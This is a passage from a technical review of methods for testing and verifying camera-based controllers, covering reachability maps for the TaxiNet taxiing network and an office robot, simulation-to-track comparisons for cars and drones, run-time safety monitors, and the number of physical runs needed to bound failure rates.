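The result is approximate because the network is never tested on pictures from between the grid points. If it made errors only within a 1-meter stretch between two points, the calculation would miss them. The method does not bound such errors, so it can label a safe state unsafe or an unsafe one safe. The cells in the taxiing proof, by contrast, cover every state, but that proof uses generated pictures.

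### What the maps revealed

Chakraborty and Bansal also computed the unsafe states for perfect perception, so any additional unsafe states are due to the network. Many of these were near the runway's edges, where an aircraft pointing outward sees little of the runway. More were on the right side than on the left because the camera is on the right wing and has a better view from the left. Julian and colleagues had already suggested studying a second camera on the left wing.

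When the aircraft started 110 meters along the runway, the unsafe region was unusually large. The network had mistaken a marking at the side of the runway for the centerline and steered toward it. The aircraft taxied normally when the researchers covered the marking with a patch in the runway's color, and also at night, when the marking was too dark to see. The researchers pasted the daytime marking into a night picture at different brightness levels, and the error in the estimated offset shrank as the marking became fainter. When the aircraft started at 190 meters near the left edge, however, it left the runway only at night, because the network could not detect the centerline.

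The taxiing proof may leave out this marking. Both studies concern the same runway, but the generator in the proof learned from pictures taken about 300 to 500 meters along it. If both studies measure from the same end, those pictures didn't include the marking.

The whole taxiing analysis took 6.5 hours. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a run from every grid state, at 6 seconds per run, would take 67.5 days. That comparison is fair for a complete map, but finding a single failure takes much less time. Random simulation needed 145 runs on average, or about 15 minutes, to find the marking problem.

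The second case is a wheeled robot that drives through a simulated office. A network takes in a color picture and outputs a point to drive to, and a planner calculates a smooth path there. The robot's state has five variables, so the grid has 24 million points and the analysis took 6.5 days, almost all of it spent rendering pictures and running the network.

The map shows the states from which the robot reaches its goal without a collision. The robot cut corners too closely around tables and chairs and tried to drive through gaps that were too narrow. It also steered into one wall. When the researchers recolored this wall in the picture to match another wall, the network chose a sensible point on the floor. In another run, the robot hit a glass door through which the floor was visible.

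### Adding weather and repairing the network

Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, replaced the grid with a neural network trained to satisfy the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, with the time of day and cloud cover as additional inputs. They trained one network for each of five runways, with about a million sampled states and a horizon of 10 seconds. The computation took about 15 hours, compared with 19 for a grid. The result is approximate at every state, not just between grid points.

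The aircraft's shadow was visible in the evening pictures but had little effect on this taxiing network, though it did affect the version of TaxiNet that Fremont and colleagues tested. Clouds also had little effect, because shrinking the pictures removes most of the difference in color.

Chakraborty and colleagues also compared the unsafe states with those where the network's estimate was poor. The aircraft recovered from some states where the error was large, and it left the runway from others where the error was small. A monitor that flags only large estimation errors would therefore raise false alarms and miss some unsafe states.

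They instead trained a classifier to recognize pictures from unsafe states, and the aircraft slowed by 0.01 meters per second each time the classifier flagged one. The unsafe share of the state space fell from 25.75% to 14.83%. Part of this gain may only be failures delayed past the analysis's 10-second horizon, because the aircraft needs 20 seconds to brake from 5 meters per second to a stop even if the classifier flags all 25 pictures each second.

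Retraining the taxiing network with pictures from unsafe states shrank the unsafe region by 20%. Like the specialized TaxiNet, the retrained network had a drawback. On a second runway, it failed from some states that the old network had handled. It also failed where another runway merged from the right, a situation the added pictures did not include.

### What it means to find nothing

| | VerifAI | Adaptive stress testing | Reachability from simulator pictures |
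|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Six conditions, sparsely | Sequences of picture disturbances, from one start in the tree search | All states on a grid, in fixed light |
| Are the failures realistic? | Yes, as far as X-Plane is | No, but they reveal weaknesses | Yes, after a simulation confirms them |
| Cost | Over 4,000 runs, or 33 hours of simulated taxiing | 1 to 36 hours per search | 6.5 hours for taxiing, 6.5 days for the robot |

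Random sampling is a sensible first step for a new system because it is simple and finds common failures quickly. However, it covers few of the possible combinations of conditions. Even a regular grid with four values for each of six conditions would need 4,096 runs.

Random sampling is also the only one of the three methods that puts an upper limit on the failure rate when it finds no failures. If none of 4,000 random runs had failed, the failure rate under the same distribution of conditions would be below 0.075%, with 95% confidence. Corso and colleagues give a more general formula, Hoeffding's inequality, which yields a much weaker limit of 2.1% here.

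If adaptive stress testing found no failures, some could still exist, even within the search's limits on time and disturbance strength. The six-option search shows how easily the method can miss a more likely failure sequence. A reachability map with no failures would be stronger evidence of safety for the states it covers, but it would not rule out failures between grid points or under other lighting.

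Even the 0.075% risk is not small for an aircraft that taxis every day, because it applies to a run of only 30 seconds. If each half minute of a 10-minute taxi carried that risk, the aircraft could fail in up to 1.5% of taxis.

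## Testing the findings on physical vehicles

Fremont and colleagues found all their TaxiNet failures, including those caused by the aircraft's own shadow, in the X-Plane simulator. A real aircraft might handle the same shadow without difficulty, or fail in light that causes no failures in the simulator. To find out, engineers have to repeat simulated runs on a physical vehicle and compare the results. The experiments with the F1Tenth car and with the event camera above a model runway did not include this comparison.

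### Comparing simulated and real runs

Suppose the simulator predicts that an aircraft starting 3 meters left of the centerline at 2 pm will fail to meet Boeing's 1.5-meter limit under a clear sky, but will meet it under cloud. A physical test of this prediction has four steps:

1. Reproduce the scene, with the same runway, starting position and time of day. Test the predicted pass as well as the predicted failure. The real conditions will differ slightly from the planned ones, so record them and simulate the run again with the recorded values.
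2. Measure the aircraft's true position without the camera under test, for instance with a precise satellite receiver. TaxiNet's own estimate is no use here, because a shadow that misleads the network would also hide the failure.
3. Repeat each run several times, since wind, light and timing vary.
4. Count how many runs fail in both settings, pass in both, fail only in simulation, or fail only in reality.

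These counts give two separate figures: the share of simulated failures that recur on the vehicle, and the share of simulated passes that hold.

### A full-size car and a pedestrian dummy

*Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) makes this comparison with a Lincoln sedan running the open-source driving software Apollo. In the test scenario, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates partway and walks on. The center of the car must stay more than 2.5 meters from the pedestrian.

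The team built a digital copy of a test site in California and simulated 1,294 versions of the encounter. They varied when the pedestrian sets off, how far the pedestrian walks before hesitating, and how long the hesitation lasts. The car violated the requirement in 2% of the versions. From these results the researchers chose seven test cases: two failures, three passes close to failures, and two passes surrounded by other passes. They then drove 23 runs at the site, with a dummy on a motorized platform as the pedestrian:

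| | Failed on the track | Passed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Failed in simulation | 5 | 3 |
| Passed in simulation | 1 | 14 |

Track results matched the simulation in 83% of runs overall, but less often for simulated failures (five of eight, or 62.5%) than for simulated passes (14 of 15, or 93.3%).

The researchers deliberately chose many failing cases, so these percentages don't measure how many real failures the simulator would miss in ordinary use. If they had picked cases at random, only about 20 of every 1,000 would have been simulated failures, and 12 or 13 of those would have recurred on the track. If one in 15 of the other 980 also failed on the track, the simulator would have missed 65 failures. This estimate is probably too high, since ten of the 15 runs came from cases chosen because they were close to failing. All five runs from the clearly safe cases passed, but five runs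 are far too few to establish a low failure rate.

Repeating the runs was essential because one simulated failure produced two failures and two passes on the track, so a single run could have given either result. In another case, the car and pedestrian stayed at least 5.85 meters apart in simulation but came as close as 1.94 meters in one of three real runs. That case had the second-largest simulated safety margin of the seven, so a large margin in simulation did not guarantee one on the track.

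The study provides little evidence about cameras. The car carried three, but Apollo detected obstacles with lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The researchers also attributed only one of the six track failures to perception. In that one, Apollo did not detect the dummy for at least a second, and the car hit it. They attributed four others, in which the car kept switching between yielding and going first, to planning, and the last to a wrong prediction of the pedestrian's path.

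Fremont and colleagues also measured how far real trajectories departed from simulated ones. If that distance had a known limit, any simulated pass with a larger margin would guarantee a real pass. They simulated each of the four runs with accurate position logs five times under its recorded conditions. The largest deviation along a trajectory, in a measure that counts a meter and a second equally, averaged between 5 and 11. The safest of the seven simulated cases cleared the requirement by only 3.45 meters, so none could support such a guarantee.

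Some of the mismatch came from the experiment itself. An operator started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended. In the simulator, Apollo would not drive from the real starting position, so the team had to shift that position slightly. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, perhaps because the simulator did not correctly model the effect of a slight uphill slope.

### Small cars that steer by camera

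In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) tested networks that steer directly from camera images. They used a one-sixteenth-scale car on an 11-meter track and built a copy of the car, track and room in a simulator. Three types of network each drove 50 laps in both settings without leaving the track.

The researchers then altered the camera images during the drive with 19 effects, such as blur, fog and changes in brightness, at five strengths each. They compared 285 pairs of one-lap runs, with one run in each pair on the physical car and the other in simulation. They scored each run by whether the car left the track, whether it recovered, and how early the failure occurred. The scores matched in 165 pairs (58%), were worse on the physical car in 76, and were worse in simulation in 44.

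A simple count of passes and failures shows closer agreement. Two of the published tables together imply that about 181 pairs failed in both settings, 61 passed in both, 25 failed only on the physical car and 18 failed only in simulation. (The tables disagree by one or two runs per network, so these counts are approximate.)

| | Full-size car | Small cars |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated failures that recurred | 62.5% | About 91% |
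| Simulated passes that held | 93.3% | About 71% |
| Share of all physical runs that failed | 26% | 72% |

The pattern is the reverse of the full-size car's, but the two simulators' percentages can't be compared without accounting for how often each car failed in the physical runs. Many of the image effects were so strong that the small car failed in 72% of its physical runs. If its simulator had picked failures at random, about 72% of them would still have recurred on the physical car, and 28% of its passes would have held. For the full-size car, random picks would have given 26% and 74%. Both simulators did better than chance, but the reversed pattern does not show that the small car's simulator was better at predicting failures.

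The size of the gap depended on the type of change. With altered contrast, brightness or color saturation, the cars drove 18 of 45 laps without failure in simulation but only 7 of 45 in reality. With reduced image quality, such as coarse pixels, the physical cars drove slightly more laps without failure than the simulated cars, 35 compared with 30.

Deliberate attacks worked better in simulation than on the physical car. Stocco and colleagues computed a pattern to push the steering to one side and added it to every image. The attacks caused failures in 32 of 36 simulated runs but only 22 of 36 physical ones, and none did more harm on the physical car than in simulation. They suggest that noise in real pictures makes such attacks less effective. The pixel disturbances that Julian and colleagues used against the taxiing network might also do less harm on a real aircraft, although they recomputed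 theirs at every step.

Stocco and colleagues trained separate networks for the simulator and the physical car, which seriously weakens the comparison. A failure that occurred in only one setting may reflect a difference between the two networks. To test whether a simulated failure transfers, an engineer would have to run the same network in both settings.

The position measurements also depended on the camera, because a second network estimated the car's position from the car's own camera images. Its average error was 2.3 centimeters on a track 52 centimeters wide. The researchers measured this error by placing the car at known positions by hand, so it may be larger when the car is moving.

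The distributions of steering commands in the two settings were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars followed different paths. The physical car made sharper and more frequent corrections, possibly because of image noise and the delay before its wheels respond. A test that compares only steering commands would have missed this difference.

The study also offers a way to choose physical tests. Stocco and colleagues ran each network many times on the same image with random neurons switched off, and used the spread of its outputs to measure uncertainty. Of the 86 tests passed in simulation, 25 failed on the physical car. Testing only the 42 with the highest uncertainty would have found 21 of these failures. In all four it would have missed, the car left the track and did not recover.

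### Learned models and reconstructed scenes

Akinwande and colleagues state that failures found in learned world models have carried over to real systems, but the paper they cite, *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026), does not test this claim. It uses a world model to monitor a two-armed robot for failures as the robot plugs in cables in a data center. The model learns from successful runs and flags a new run when its predictions become unusually uncertain.

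The alarm was right in 92% of cases on recordings of seven normal and nine failed runs, averaged over repeated calibrations. A technician controlled the robot remotely in these runs. Ward and colleagues did not search the world model for failures and then reproduce them on the robot, so their result does not show whether a failure found in a camera surrogate would occur on a vehicle.

A learned model can also make failures look like successes. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) studies robot world models that are insensitive to failure and tries to correct them with further training. In one comparison, retraining lowered the model's predictions of success for actions that fail, but also for actions that succeed. A simulated pass from such a model would be weak evidence until someone had tested the model on failures from the real robot.

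The evidence is better for Gaussian splat scenes, which are clouds of colored blobs that a program fits to photographs. For *SOUS VIDE*, Low, Adang and colleagues (2024) filmed four places with a handheld camera for two to three minutes each and turned the videos into splat scenes. In each scene, a conventional controller with access to the drone's exact state flew many short simulated flights. They then trained a network to imitate the controller, using 100,000 to 300,000 rendered images and the matching commands.

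The team flew the resulting networks on a real drone 105 times, though the networks had not been trained on any real flights. They report that the networks coped with 30% changes in the drone's mass, 60% changes in brightness, objects that had been moved, and people walking through the camera's view. The rendered scenes therefore resemble the real places closely enough for these networks to fly.

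This does not show that the rendered images match the camera's closely enough for a proof. The network also receives height, speed and orientation from other sensors, which can make up for some errors in the images. Its training included disturbed positions and varied drone properties, so it could recover from small mistakes. A more direct test would log the drone's position during a flight, render the splat scene from the same positions, and compare the network's commands for the real and rendered images. The same images would also show how often a real pixel falls outside the color range that Li and colleagues compute for it with abstract rendering.

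### Tests of taxiing systems

The most direct physical test of the TaxiNet findings would be to run a real aircraft under the conditions of one of the simulated failures. The published accounts describe no such test.

*Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020) presents a demonstration of a safety system built around a taxiing network. According to Collins Aerospace, which led the work, the demonstration used Boeing's Deep Taxi platform and a network with a simulated defect. Cofer (2020), in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describes how the system works. While the network steers, three monitors estimate the crosstrack error by other means:

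- The GPS monitor adds up the aircraft's measured velocity over time.
- The vision monitor finds the centerline with conventional edge and pattern detection, and corrects the GPS position when its own error is smaller.
- The inertial monitor uses measured accelerations if the other two are unavailable.

The system uses the monitor with the highest confidence and predicts where the aircraft would stop. If that point is too far from the centerline, the system slows or halts the aircraft. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover, which avoids unnecessary stops on the runway.

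To provoke failures, the team trained networks on images with too little variety. At 4 pm they ran a network trained only on morning images, and at noon they ran one trained only on afternoon images. The monitors intervened both times, which shows that the safety system can catch a bad network under those conditions, but the slides report no run on a real aircraft. The same team later published a flight test of a network with run-time monitoring, cited in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023), but that network is for collision avoidance, not taxiing.

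Boeing's 2025 taxiing tests at NASA's Moffett airfield did use a real aircraft, the Cessna. Engineers on the ground sent it digital taxi instructions, and the pilots either carried them out by hand or switched on automatic taxiing. NASA reports the aircraft could follow the instructions to the runway without further pilot input. Boeing says the system combines these instructions with sensor data, and that a pilot would always monitor it.

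These reports do not include the number of runs, distances from the centerline or pilot interventions, and they do not mention TaxiNet. Warwick describes the taxi system as based on machine learning, but nothing published connects it to the networks in the verification studies. So nobody has publicly counted the four outcomes for TaxiNet or shown whether the trouble it had with shadows or runway crossings in simulation also occurs on an aircraft.

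### Checking the evidence while driving

Cofer asks whether engineers can build monitors that are easier to verify than the network they supervise. In *Certified Control*, Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) argue that this is very hard for cars. A useful monitor must be simple enough to verify, brake only with good reason, and still catch real dangers. A simple lidar monitor might brake whenever 10% of its measurements show something close by. It would stop the car on an empty road in falling snow, yet could miss a motorcycle that blocks less than 10% of the view. Recognizing snow would prevent the false stops but make the monitor much more complicated.

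Their solution is to make the main driving software, which can be as complex as necessary, supply evidence for each action. The software selects sensor measurements that show the action is safe and passes them to the monitor as a certificate. The sensors sign their measurements so that the software cannot invent any. To drive straight ahead, for example, the software selects lidar measurements that reach far enough down the road and lie close enough together to rule out an obstacle above a certain size. The monitor only has to check the distances and spacing, and it blocks or replaces the action if the check fails.

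Jackson and colleagues formally verified the lidar check and tried the system on a model race car. They also designed certificates for lane following, but had not formally verified them. For a camera, a certificate could contain the picture and the lines that the software identified as lane markings. This is weaker evidence than a lidar measurement, which shows that the beam's path was clear, because a repaired crack in the road may look like a lane line in a picture.

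With such a monitor, less software has to be correct, but the car still depends on its sensors, brakes and steering. Physical tests are therefore needed to check whether the certificates are valid in real conditions and how often the monitor stops the car unnecessarily.

### What physical runs can prove

If, in even one physical run, an aircraft starts in a cell that was proved safe but leaves the runway, at least one of the proof's assumptions is false for that aircraft. To help find out which, an engineer can check the recorded data for steering commands outside the computed ranges and compare the aircraft's measured motion with the equations.

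Runs without a failure only limit how often failures occur. If each run has an independent probability *p* of failing, the chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the number of failure-free runs needed for 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*:

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

A limit of 1% requires 299 runs, and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. If one run fails, the 1% limit requires 473.

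At the test site in California, eight people needed half a day to set up the pedestrian scenario and another half day for about 25 runs. At that pace, 299 runs would take 12 half days after the setup, and 2,995 would take 120.

The limit applies only to conditions like those in the test. If all 299 runs are on one clear afternoon, they don't test taxiing in rain or early in the morning. They also count as fewer than 299 independent runs if they share the same shadow or patch of worn paint.

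Testing becomes impractical when failures are very rare. Jackson and colleagues cite an estimate that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles to show, with 95% confidence, that they cause fewer deaths than human drivers, who cause about one per 100 million miles. (The formula gives 300 million for exactly one death per 100 million miles, and 275 million for a rate of 1.09.) They add that any change to the code invalidates the evidence. Retraining a network also invalidates it, so each retrained version of TaxiNet would need its own 299 runs.
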